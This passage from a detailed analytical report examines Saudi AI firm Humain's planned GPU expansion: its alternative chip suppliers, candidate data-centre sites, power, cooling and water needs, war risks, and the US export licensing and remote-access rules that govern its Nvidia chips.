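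The year's target of 13,000 AMD MI355X GPUs is more than twice the 6,000 GPUs in the first phase of the October Nvidia plan. Each MI355X has the same memory capacity and speed as an Nvidia B300. An MI355X can draw up to 1.4 kilowatts, so 13,000 of them could use about 18 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers. AMD did not say how many were running in August.

The next AMD phase is also larger than Humain's Nvidia expansion. AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to install up to 250 megawatts of MI400-series GPUs, about three times the 84 megawatts in the October plan. Installation is due to start in 2027, with the first capacity online in the second half of that year. The three companies will build it through a joint venture in which they are all investors. They are also the venture's "exclusive technology partners", according to AMD (2025), so its data centres will probably use few Nvidia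 GPUs.

The joint venture's plans have also changed. In November 2025 the companies expected it to begin operations in 2026, with a first phase of 100 megawatts using AMD's MI450 GPUs. In August 2026 AMD announced the larger phase for 2027 without mentioning those 100 megawatts. It kept the venture's target of up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 and said the work remained "on track". The MI355X systems show that Humain can get AMD hardware into service, but their chips are from an earlier generation than the MI450s planned for the venture's first phase.

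Qualcomm, an American company best known for phone chips, is a smaller supplier. SemiAnalysis noted that Qualcomm's 200-megawatt agreement with Humain grew out of a non-binding memorandum from May 2025. By March 2026 Humain had begun installing Qualcomm's racks, according to MEA Tech Watch. In September TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reported that the software company Adobe would move some of its regional work, captioning data for AI, onto Qualcomm chips at Humain. This suggests some of the chips are ready for customers, but neither report gives the number of megawatts in service.

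Because Humain has other suppliers, the Nvidia figures are a poor measure of the whole company. Humain could fall far short of 600,000 Nvidia GPUs and still build a very large amount of computing capacity. The other suppliers' systems also need the same buildings, grid connections and money as Nvidia's, so a large AMD phase in 2027 could slow the Nvidia one.

### A retreat or a schedule

The October plan can look like a retreat. In 2025 Humain spoke of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, but its latest expansion has 27,000. About two-fifths of the power seems to restate an earlier goal, and most of the plan still depends on final agreements. The supercomputer that was supposed to come first has not appeared in public. If Humain expected to reach its original numbers on time, it would probably be announcing larger phases by now.

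Humain may have moved from distant totals to smaller amounts of capacity that it can deliver. The 2025 agreements gave a maximum size and a period of years, with few intermediate steps. The October plan divides the capacity by chip generation and customer, and gives target months for the Vera Rubin machines. Outsiders can check those details, so Humain will find it harder to miss a target unnoticed. The AMD venture now also has a defined next phase, along with a distant gigawatt target.

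Smaller phases also make commercial sense. GPUs lose value while they sit unused for lack of a building or a tenant, and Middle East AI News reported that Humain had launched each of its clusters with large customer agreements in place. A company that buys chips as customers commit to them will announce 14, 20 or 50 megawatts at a time. Buying later can also get Humain better hardware. The October plan has 1.5 times as many GPUs as the 2025 supercomputer, but about 4.4 times as much computing in H100-equivalents (200,000 ÷ 45,000).

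Humain has not withdrawn either of its 2025 targets. Reports of the cloud's launch repeated the 500-megawatt plan, and the October expansion is a believable step towards it, though late. To reach the other target, 600,000 chips, Humain would need to install them far faster than it has so far or than its published schedule shows. The October plan makes the most sense if the company is no longer building to that number.

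## Where the computers will stand and what will power them

Humain has not named a site for the 84 megawatts, but most of the places where it is building will not be ready in time. It needs space for 14 megawatts of HGX B300 servers starting in the last quarter of 2026, the US customer's 50 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems by June 2027, and another 20 megawatts by August. Three options could be ready in time: a data centre that a contractor should finish around March 2027, rented space in existing buildings, and Humain's first two data centres, which are already late.

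### Sites that could be ready by mid-2027

Humain planned to open its first two data centres, in Riyadh and in Dammam on the Gulf coast, in the second quarter of 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. It does not appear to have announced the opening of either. Its AMD systems were running by 31 August, so it has some space in use, but AMD did not say whether that space is in the first halls at Riyadh or Dammam, in rented premises, or elsewhere. If either data centre opens at close to its planned size of up to 100 megawatts, it could hold the whole October expansion.

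The best-documented candidate is a 50-megawatt data centre that Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi technology company, is building for Humain. Arab News' *Saudi PIF-backed Humain awards AI data center project to MIS* (2025) gave 15 February 2026 as the expected signing date, and the companies signed the contract in March. Sharikat Mubasher's *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN* (2026) says the contract runs for 12 months, so MIS should finish around March 2027. That would leave about three months to install the US customer's machines before the June target.

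The data centre's capacity also matches the US customer's 50 megawatts, but this is weak evidence because 50 is a common figure in Humain's deals. The match may not be exact either, because if MIS's figure covers the whole building, only 36 to 45 megawatts would be left for the computers (50 divided by a PUE of 1.4 or 1.1).

In August, Humain expanded the project to 250 megawatts. MIS told the Saudi stock exchange that it would build the extra 200 megawatts in phases and that the first data centre was still on schedule, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW*. Fortune (2026) reported that the project could eventually grow to 1 gigawatt. If MIS builds the next phase as quickly as it plans to build the first, it would finish around the end of August 2027, barely in time for Humain Cloud's 20 megawatts.

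The expansion also depends heavily on one contractor, MIS. *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026) reports that the contract is now worth 8.76 billion riyals ($2.34 billion), about seven times MIS's 2025 revenue. A company growing that fast may have trouble finding enough engineers and equipment for every phase at once.

Humain would probably do best to rent data-centre space for the first 14 megawatts. Many operators provide space, power and cooling for a customer's own computers, which is called co-location or hosting. Humain already uses MIS for this, and in October 2025 awarded it a 51-million-riyal contract to host a "high-density AI cluster", according to Argaam's *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN* (2025). Mubasher's *MIS, HUMAIN collaborate to boost Saudi tech sector* reported a second hosting award in June 2026, worth more than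 30 percent of MIS's 2025 revenue, or at least 380 million riyals. That is over seven times the value of the first contract. MIS did not give the capacity of either.

MIS is expanding existing data centres by 72 megawatts, which could provide space for these machines. Zawya reported that MIS expected the first 24 megawatts to affect its accounts from early 2026 to early 2027. In September, the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) said in *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (2026) that MIS would invest $1.2 billion to reach 192 megawatts in total. HGX B300 servers can run on air cooling, so they would fit into an ordinary hall more easily than Vera Rubin racks.

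### Sites that will open too late

Humain's other projects are larger or better known, but their own schedules put them beyond August 2027.

In Riyadh, Humain and Center3, the data-centre arm of the Saudi telecom company STC, are developing a site that will eventually reach 50 megawatts. The first phase will have an IT load of 16.2 megawatts and take 16 months to build, according to *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (Iqbal, 2026). Iqbal reported the contract on 6 October 2026, so the phase should be complete around February 2028. The finished site will have one standard hall of 5 megawatts and four high-density halls of 11.2 megawatts each, so the first phase probably consists of the standard hall and one high-density hall (5 + 11.2 = 16.2).

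Humain invited bids for a much larger data centre at Al-Saad, in east Riyadh, six days before it announced the Nvidia expansion. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated the contract at $1 billion for 100 megawatts, with an option to double the capacity. Even if Humain had chosen a contractor the same day, a 12-month build would have ended in October 2027. But choosing a contractor can take most of a year. The Saudi data and AI authority issued a tender for a 20-megawatt data centre near Riyadh in August 2024 and awarded the contract the following July, according to MEED's *Saudi authority awards Salboukh data centre contract* (2025).

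Humain also plans to build a 6-gigawatt campus at Al-Saad. MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026) described a 24-square-kilometre site with six 1-gigawatt plots. The site still needs roads, drains, water pipes and its own electricity network, and MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported only on 24 September that a contractor had been chosen for that work. MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026) lists the campus's completion date as November 2029 and its cost as about $48 billion.

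At Oxagon on the Red Sea, Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt started construction at the end of August 2026. They expect the first 100 megawatts in 2028, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). Reports of the Nebius agreement in October gave a slightly earlier date, the last quarter of 2027, but that would still be too late. The project has also shrunk since February 2025, when an agreement called for a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts to operate by 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

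| Site | Planned capacity | Progress | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space rented from MIS | not published | second contract awarded June 2026 | possibly now |
| Data centre built by MIS | 50 MW, later 250 MW | under construction | about March 2027 for the first 50 MW (calculated) |
| First Riyadh and Dammam data centres | up to 100 MW each | under construction in March 2026 | unknown; originally mid-2026 |
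| Center3 site, Riyadh | 16.2 MW, later 50 MW | contractor chosen by October 2026 | about February 2028 (calculated) |
| Oxagon | first 100 MW of 360 MW | construction began August 2026 | 2028, or late 2027 at the earliest |
| Al-Saad data centre | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | tender issued October 2026 | 2028 or later (estimated) |
| Al-Saad campus | 6 GW | infrastructure contractor chosen by September 2026 | November 2029 |

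Humain will have enough sites for the 84 megawatts only if MIS finishes on time and at least one other site opens, because the 50-megawatt data centre cannot hold all 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin.

Other customers and suppliers will want the same space, including the AMD and Cisco venture, whose next phase also starts in 2027. The agreement with Together AI includes a new 250-megawatt data centre, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*. Another 250-megawatt project, with the Australian operator AirTrunk, was still at the bidding stage in April, according to MEED's *Firms prepare bids for 250MW Airtrunk data centre* (2026). Nebius could take half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon.

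### From land to running computers

A developer that starts with empty land first needs a lease, permits and a commitment to supply electricity. The grid company studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new load, reserves capacity and chooses where the site will connect. It may then have to enlarge a substation or build one. Meanwhile the developer puts up the building and installs transformers, backup generators and cooling. Engineers usually test these systems with large electric heaters that imitate the computers before they bring in the expensive chips. They then connect the racks to power, coolant and the network, check for leaks and run the machines at full load for days or weeks to find faulty parts.

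The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) published lead times for several of these steps in *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026). The catalogue advertises the kingdom to investors, so its figures are better read as good outcomes than as averages. The next table combines them with the construction times in Humain's contracts and an estimate for transformers from IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a press release on Saudi data centres.

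| Step | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Land allocation | under 2 months |
| Building permit, after the developer submits a masterplan | 2 months |
| Approval of a treated-water connection | 11 weeks |
| Temporary power for construction | 6 months |
| Construction of the data centre | 12 months (MIS) to 16 months (Center3) |
| Whole project, with a full grid connection | under 27 to 30 months |
| Transformers, worldwide | 2 to 4 years |

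The paperwork and the building are quick compared with the electrical work. A project that needed 27 to 30 months to get a full grid connection would have had to start between December 2024 and March 2025 to be connected by June 2027. PIF launched Humain only in May 2025, so Humain must be relying on a faster connection, temporary power, or sites that already had electricity. MCIT also offers investors a time to market of 10 to 24 months in another part of its catalogue, perhaps for sites that already have electricity.

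Transformers are a particular problem because a site needs them in several sizes. Humain's campus at Al-Saad will take electricity at 380,000 volts and step it down to 132,000 and then 33,000 before it reaches the individual data centres, which lower the voltage again. The infrastructure tender includes a main supply point that could power about a third of the campus. It is rated at 2,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and one MVA is roughly one megawatt.

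The October plan needs far less power, about 95 to 118 megawatts including cooling. The smaller of the campus's two planned substations, rated at 200 MVA, could supply all of it. A developer can sometimes get equipment of that size by taking over another project's order, or can avoid the wait by using an existing substation. The loan Humain received in November for grid works will help with future sites, but it cannot shorten the wait for new equipment.

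At a site that already has power, cooling is the most likely cause of delay. A hall designed for air cooling would need new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, and possibly stronger floors, to house Vera Rubin racks. MIS can build these into the 50-megawatt data centre from the start if Humain told it early enough which machines to expect. Vera Rubin has different power and cooling requirements from the Blackwell systems that Humain was ordering when it chose MIS in December 2025.

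### Saudi capacity and the targets for 2030

Saudi data centres had 467 megawatts of capacity in early 2026, according to the communications ministry, whose catalogue confirms the figure in rounded form. IT Business Net attributes the figure to the ministry, citing a Saudi Press Agency report of 15 August, and puts the number of facilities at more than 60. The press release describes the 467 megawatts as load "actually drawing power", but the ministry calls it capacity, so actual use is probably lower.

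Saudi Arabia's data center capacity rose by 27 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, from 440 at the end of 2025. At that rate, the country would take more than nine months to add the 84 megawatts in Humain's plan.

The press release gives a national target of 1.5 gigawatts by 2030, taken from documents of the Vision 2030 economic programme. But MCIT's August 2026 catalogue lists an ambition of 3 gigawatts by 2030 for AI data centres alone. The higher figure has probably replaced the lower one, since it is newer and comes directly from the ministry.

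Two figures have been reported for Humain's goal. In September 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) still gave it as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Two months later, Arab News reported 3 gigawatts, which is as much as the ministry expects from the entire country. Humain may have raised its goal, but a mix-up between the national and company figures seems more likely, so 1.9 gigawatts is the safer number to use for Humain.

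The 2034 goal of 6.6 gigawatts is more consistent. S&P Global places that capacity near Riyadh and Dammam, and the Al-Saad campus would provide most of it. Even Humain's 2030 plan would require it to build, in under five years, about four times the capacity that all Saudi operators had running in early 2026.

### Electricity and fuel

The expansion would use about 736 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year if it ran constantly at its full 84 megawatts (84 MW × 8,760 hours). If the 84 megawatts cover only the IT equipment, cooling would bring the total to between 830 and 1,030 gigawatt-hours. Actual use would be lower.

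The Saudi grid delivered 160.5 terawatt-hours to customers in the first half of 2025, according to IT Business Net. Doubling that gives about 321 terawatt-hours (321,000 gigawatt-hours) a year, probably a slight underestimate because the second half includes most of the hot season. Humain's 736 gigawatt-hours would be 0.23 percent of that. The expansion would use about a quarter as much electricity as data centres in the United Arab Emirates did in 2025, which Wood Mackenzie estimated at about 3 terawatt-hours, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026).

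Saudi Arabia has enough generating capacity for the October plan. MCIT advertises 12.8 gigawatts of available power across the grid, more than a hundred times what the expansion needs. Getting that power to a particular site is harder. The larger targets would demand much more from the grid, since 6.6 gigawatts running continuously would use 58 terawatt-hours a year, or 18 percent of current electricity deliveries.

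Power stations that burn natural gas and oil generate most of the kingdom's electricity. Solar power is growing quickly from a small base, and the government wants renewable sources to make up about half of the mix by 2030. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and an oil-fired one about 0.75. Generating Humain's 736 gigawatt-hours a year entirely from gas and oil would emit between 290,000 and 550,000 tonnes annually.

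Amin promised in 2025 that the first 100 megawatts of the AMD venture would run entirely on renewable energy, according to The American Bazaar (2025). Humain does not appear to have promised the same for the Nvidia expansion. Matching 736 gigawatt-hours over a year would take about 340 megawatts of solar panels, assuming they averaged a quarter of their maximum output, and the computers would still need batteries or other power stations at night.

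Gas supply also depends on the oil trade. Some of the gas that Gulf power stations burn comes out of the ground with crude, so producers collect less of it when they pump less oil. In October 2026 the Saudi energy minister said the kingdom could temporarily convert a gas pipeline to carry crude for export and return it to gas before the summer, MEED reported on 30 November. Humain plans to bring its Vera Rubin machines into service between June and August, when electricity demand peaks because of air conditioning. If the pipeline returned to gas late, power stations might have to burn more oil, though a load as small as Humain's would add little to the shortage.

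### Heat and water

Summer afternoons in Riyadh are often hotter than 43 °C. Vera Rubin's cooling liquid has a 45 °C limit, and in practice fans and radiators can keep it there only when the outside air is several degrees cooler than that. They could cool the racks for most of the year, including most summer nights, but on the hottest afternoons Humain would need chillers or evaporative cooling, which uses water.

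Air-cooled B300 servers are harder to keep cool than Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia's DGX version requires air no warmer than 30 °C, so a hall of them in Riyadh would need chillers or evaporative cooling for much of the year. The first phase has a sixth of the plan's power, but it could need more cooling equipment per megawatt than the Vera Rubin systems.

Evaporating a cubic metre of water removes about 0.7 megawatt-hours of heat. If Humain cooled all 84 megawatts this way around the clock, it would evaporate about 3,000 cubic metres a day and use some more to flush out the salts that build up in the pipes. This is close to a worst case, since a system that used evaporation only on hot afternoons would need far less.

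Saudi Arabia has no permanent rivers, and much of Riyadh's drinking water travels hundreds of kilometres by pipeline from desalination plants on the coast. Data centres can use treated wastewater instead. MCIT puts the country's treated-water capacity at more than 6 million cubic metres a day, so even the worst case would use about 0.05 percent of it. As with electricity, Humain would have to get the water to its data centres, and the ministry's 11 weeks covers only approval of the connection.

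Dammam is closer to the desalination plants, but the humid coastal air slows evaporation, so a cooling system there cannot bring water down to as low a temperature. That matters less for Vera Rubin, which can be cooled with warm water, than for servers that need cool air. Wherever Humain builds, it must size the electrical supply for the hottest hour of the year, even if the annual average PUE is low.

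### The war with Iran

The US war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has added a danger that Humain did not have to plan for when it set its original schedule. El Chmouri and Sazonov reported in August that data centres had become targets in the war, but did not name any or describe outages. Humain does not appear to have reported damage to its own sites.

A strike on power lines can shut down a data centre without hitting the site itself. MEED described how transmission companies in the region rerouted electricity after lines were damaged and put up replacement pylons within weeks. Batteries and diesel generators can keep a data centre running for hours or days, but not usually for weeks without regular fuel deliveries. A second grid connection along a separate route therefore protects it much better, though it adds cost and requires more of the electrical equipment that already takes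 longest to obtain.

Shipping is another weakness. Dammam's port lies inside the Strait of Hormuz, which the war closed to normal traffic. GPUs can travel by air, but large transformers and chillers usually go by sea. Humain could land them at Red Sea ports and move them overland to Riyadh or Dammam, but that takes longer and is difficult for the heaviest loads. Air freight can also be disrupted. Bahrain closed its airspace for 40 days, and its national airline kept flying from Dammam during the closure.

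Oxagon has the safest location of Humain's main sites, more than 1,000 kilometres from the Gulf and with its own access to the Red Sea, but it will open too late for this plan. Riyadh is inland, so air defences would have more time to respond there than at Dammam, but Iranian missiles can reach both. MCIT counts more than 15 undersea cables carrying the country's data traffic on three international routes, and expects seven routes by 2030. Losing one cable would therefore be more likely to slow connections than to cut them off.

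Since the war began, Humain has expanded the MIS contract, started work at Oxagon and issued the Al-Saad tender. It told Hancock in September that its timeline was on track despite the fighting. The long-term timeline may well be intact, but the Riyadh and Dammam data centres missed their opening date during the war's first months, and Humain has not said whether the fighting caused the delay.

Property insurance normally excludes war damage, so Humain or its customers would need separate cover for the chips. Spreading the 84 megawatts across several sites would limit the loss from any one attack. That works for Humain Cloud, whose customers mostly run separate jobs. But if the US customer wants to train large models, it will need its GPUs, about 15,000 of them, close together, where one strike or power failure could stop them all.

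## US permission to export the chips

Exporting Nvidia's most powerful chips to Saudi Arabia requires permission from the US government. Humain received permission in November 2025 for what should be enough chips for the first 14 megawatts of the October plan, but by most ways of counting not enough for all 84. Neither Humain nor the US government has announced any further permission.

### How the controls work

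The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover the chips, the servers and racks that contain them, and related software and technology. They still apply after a machine leaves the United States, so a Saudi owner may need a licence to resell a server abroad or pass it to another company inside the kingdom. They also cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia GPUs made in Taiwan.

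BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category begins at 4,800, though it also includes some slower chips with high performance for their silicon area. On Nvidia's published speeds, a B300 in an HGX server has a TPP of 54,000, which is 11 times the 4,800 threshold, and a Rubin GPU has a TPP of 140,000, which is 29 times the threshold.

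The destination then determines whether an exporter needs a licence. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Saudi Arabia is in Group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS said in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) that it was enforcing the licence requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belong to certain favoured groups. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau need a licence wherever they operate.

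The exporter, often Nvidia or the manufacturer that builds its chips into servers, normally applies for the licence. For example, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that Nvidia obtained the licence for chips that American companies would run in the United Arab Emirates. An application lists the goods, their quantity, the company receiving them and the end users. BIS can attach conditions on resale, who may use the machines, site security and regular reporting.

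BIS keeps individual licences confidential, but it sometimes publishes the general terms on which it will approve them. It did so for China in January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS by default refused to license Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell. It now reviews applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case if the chips meet several conditions, such as being commercially available in the United States. It has published nothing comparable for Humain.

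### The approval of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to Humain and to G42, a state-backed AI company in the UAE. It allowed them to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. According to Newsio (2025), this was a major reversal, because the US had previously resisted direct exports to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf.

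The department's wording does not make it entirely clear whether the two companies must share the 35,000. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) and Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* both reported that each company would get that amount. The calculations below assume the same.

Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish these requirements, and at the time BIS was still discussing them with the companies. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, supports the exports but objected to the secrecy in a January 2026 memo. He wanted the department to publish standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries, and to set a timetable from approval to delivery.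 Without these, he argued, chipmakers and data-centre operators would struggle to plan their investments.

The department also did not explain what "equivalent" means. Bloomberg took it to mean chips with the same computing power as 35,000 GB300s. This is the most natural reading, because a simple limit on the number of chips would not need the word "equivalent". BIS also often sets limits by performance, as it did in its November 2026 rule. But computing power depends on the number format, and the department did not specify one.

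### Whether the plan fits

If each GPU counts as one toward the approved number, the October plan's 27,000 GPUs fit under the approval and leave room for 8,000 more. Including the roughly 470 GPUs that Humain Cloud was already running in September makes little difference.

Humain's whole plan exceeds the permitted 35,000 GB300s when counted by performance. The next table converts Humain's GPUs into GB300s using Nvidia's published speeds. A B300 in an HGX server counts as 0.9 of a GB300 in every row except the first, because Nvidia runs the chip slightly faster in its GB300 racks. The last column leaves out the roughly 15,000 Rubin GPUs for the unnamed US customer. The percentages are shares of the 35,000 limit.

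| Way of counting | One Rubin GPU, in GB300s | Whole plan, in GB300s | Without the US customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for one | 1.0 | 27,000 (77%) | 12,000 (34%) |
| 16-bit speed | 1.6 | 39,000 (111%) | 15,000 (43%) |
| TPP | 2.3 | 54,400 (155%) | 19,400 (55%) |
| 8-bit speed | 3.5 | 78,900 (225%) | 26,400 (75%) |

The whole plan fits within the export limit only if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts each Rubin GPU as no more than about 1.4 GB300s. BIS will probably compare the chips by total processing performance (TPP), since it already uses TPP to decide which chips to control. By that measure, Humain could install all 6,000 B300s and about 12,700 of the 21,000 Rubin GPUs before reaching the limit.

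If the US customer's chips have a separate licence, the remaining 34 megawatts would fit within the allowance on every measure, leaving at least a quarter of it unused.

However, Humain may need some of that allowance for other machines. The supercomputer it announced in 2025 would use 18,000 GB300s. Adding these would bring the total to 45,000 if chips are counted one for one. Counted by TPP, the total would be 37,400 even without the US customer's chips. Humain has not said how many chips were in its first Nvidia shipment, which came 40 days after the approval, so it is unclear how much of the allowance it has already used.

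The 35,000 allowance may cover everything Humain buys from American suppliers, including AMD's chips, because the department authorised "advanced American semiconductors" and used the GB300 only as a unit of measurement. AMD's MI355X has about the same 8-bit speed as a GB300. If the 13,000 AMD GPUs Humain planned to deploy in 2026 came out of the same allowance, the October plan would exceed it even if each chip counted as one GB300. AMD could equally have a separate licence.

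The approval also may not cover Vera Rubin. The word "equivalent" suggests that Humain can choose other models, but a licence normally identifies the products it covers, and Vera Rubin was not yet on sale in November 2025. No later approval for Humain, or for sending Vera Rubin to Saudi Arabia, appears to be public, but BIS does not normally announce licences, so one may still exist.

If Humain needs another approval, it has little time. The first approval came six months after Humain and Nvidia announced their partnership. Another six-month wait, starting in December 2026, would end in June 2027, the month Humain wants the US customer's machines ready.

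### The exemption for the United Arab Emirates

Some buyers in the UAE no longer need a licence. Since 10 July 2026, exporters have been able to send advanced chips there freely if the company receiving them and all the end users are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

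Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the list. The rule gives the commerce secretary 30 days to decide on a request to join the list. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a UAE investment company. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advised exporters to confirm that the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

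Saudi Arabia does not appear to have any such exemption. BIS justified its treatment of the UAE by citing the country's military and commercial ties with the United States, its system for controlling sensitive exports and its help in the war with Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Saudi Arabia could make parts of the same case, and it has an AI partnership agreement with the United States, but BIS would have to change its rules to give Saudi Arabia the same treatment.

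A Saudi rule identical to the UAE's might not help Humain, because the UAE exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations. BIS would have to list Humain by name, as it did with G42 and Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS grants them a new one. Humain would find it hard to become a US company, since PIF and Aramco own all of it.

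### Whether a US customer changes the requirement

The chips need an export licence even if Humain's customer is American, because the requirement depends mainly on where the chips are going. The UAE list exempts eight American companies, but only for machines in the UAE. If one of them is Humain's customer, it could put the same Rubin GPUs in Abu Dhabi without a licence but would need one for Riyadh. That gives Humain's main regional competitor an advantage in speed and certainty.

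The customer's nationality could still affect whose licence covers the chips. If Humain buys the chips and rents them out, they would probably count against its own limit of 35,000, since the Commerce Department authorised Humain to purchase them. If the customer buys them and pays Humain only for space, power and cooling, Nvidia or a server maker could apply for a licence with the American customer as end user. Nvidia's licence for American operators in the UAE, which covered no chips for G42, is a precedent.

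BIS would probably find the second arrangement easier to approve, because it could hold an American company responsible for the machines. Humain would still control the building, so BIS would want assurances about who could enter it and what would happen if the customer left. The National's description of the October plan fits either arrangement.

### The rule of November 2026

Under US controls until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia GPU could usually rent the same chip in a third country. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not fall under the export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

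BIS narrowed the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

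Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Wiley called it "long-awaited", so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its content. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because of a recent presidential order.

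The US Commerce Department's AI export rule is an interim final rule. It is already in force, but BIS can revise it after considering public comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Combs (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, described the rule less exactly as final.

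#### What it means for Saudi Arabia

The rule keeps the licence requirement for exports to Saudi Arabia. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and that BIS never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule restores the earlier licence requirement for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

BIS also extended the requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. But BIS says it exempts companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, from needing a licence in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American company can therefore put Nvidia chips in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one for Saudi Arabia.

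For Humain Cloud, the new limit on remote access matters most. BIS set it at 12 million TPP for each data centre, equal to about 222 B300s or 86 Rubin GPUs. A Chinese customer could use one Vera Rubin rack, which comes to about 10 million TPP, but a second would put the data centre over the limit. The limit applies to the combined use of all such customers, so Humain could not avoid it by taking several small ones. Even at launch, the cloud's 1.1 megawatts provided roughly twice the limit in total computing power.

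Humain also could not avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources and balance work as one system. The rule covers later changes of use as well, so an operator that imported chips for Saudi customers may need a licence before renting a large block of them to a Chinese company.

Operators that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports. Nothing public suggests that this applies to Humain. But every large cloud company now has to check its customers more carefully, because a business registered in Europe or the Gulf may have a Chinese parent.

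BIS also warned that it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. Saudi Arabia already needs licences, so the threat to Humain is that BIS could approve fewer or none.

### How compliance is checked

BIS said it would monitor Humain's compliance "on an ongoing basis" but did not say how. It usually relies on reports from exporters and buyers, shipment records, and visits to sites that use controlled goods. It has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the authorities there. The Commerce Department's statement about Humain did not mention a similar post in Saudi Arabia.

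An inspector could verify most of the hardware in a short visit by counting the racks and comparing serial numbers with the shipping records. The October plan's Rubin GPUs would fill about 292 racks, and the B300 servers would fill about 188 more at four servers to a rack. One visit would not show where the machines will be a month later, so BIS would need repeated visits or an automatic check.

Nvidia is developing a system to verify the location of its chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported on 30 November that Nvidia would require cloud providers outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence for this. Nvidia has not given a start date. Humain Cloud seems to be the kind of provider the requirement is meant for.

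Systems of this kind usually time how long a chip takes to respond to a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is within a certain distance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to detect a chip's move from Riyadh to Shanghai, but not its move to another building in Riyadh.

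Location checks cannot show who is using a chip over a network. To enforce the new limit on remote access, BIS depends largely on cloud companies to identify their customers, trace who owns them and measure how much computing they use. Humain has a commercial reason to do this properly, since a serious violation could cut off its supply of American chips, but it also has an incentive to check less carefully when a large customer wants to use idle machines.

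### The debate over chips for the Gulf

#### Market share and influence

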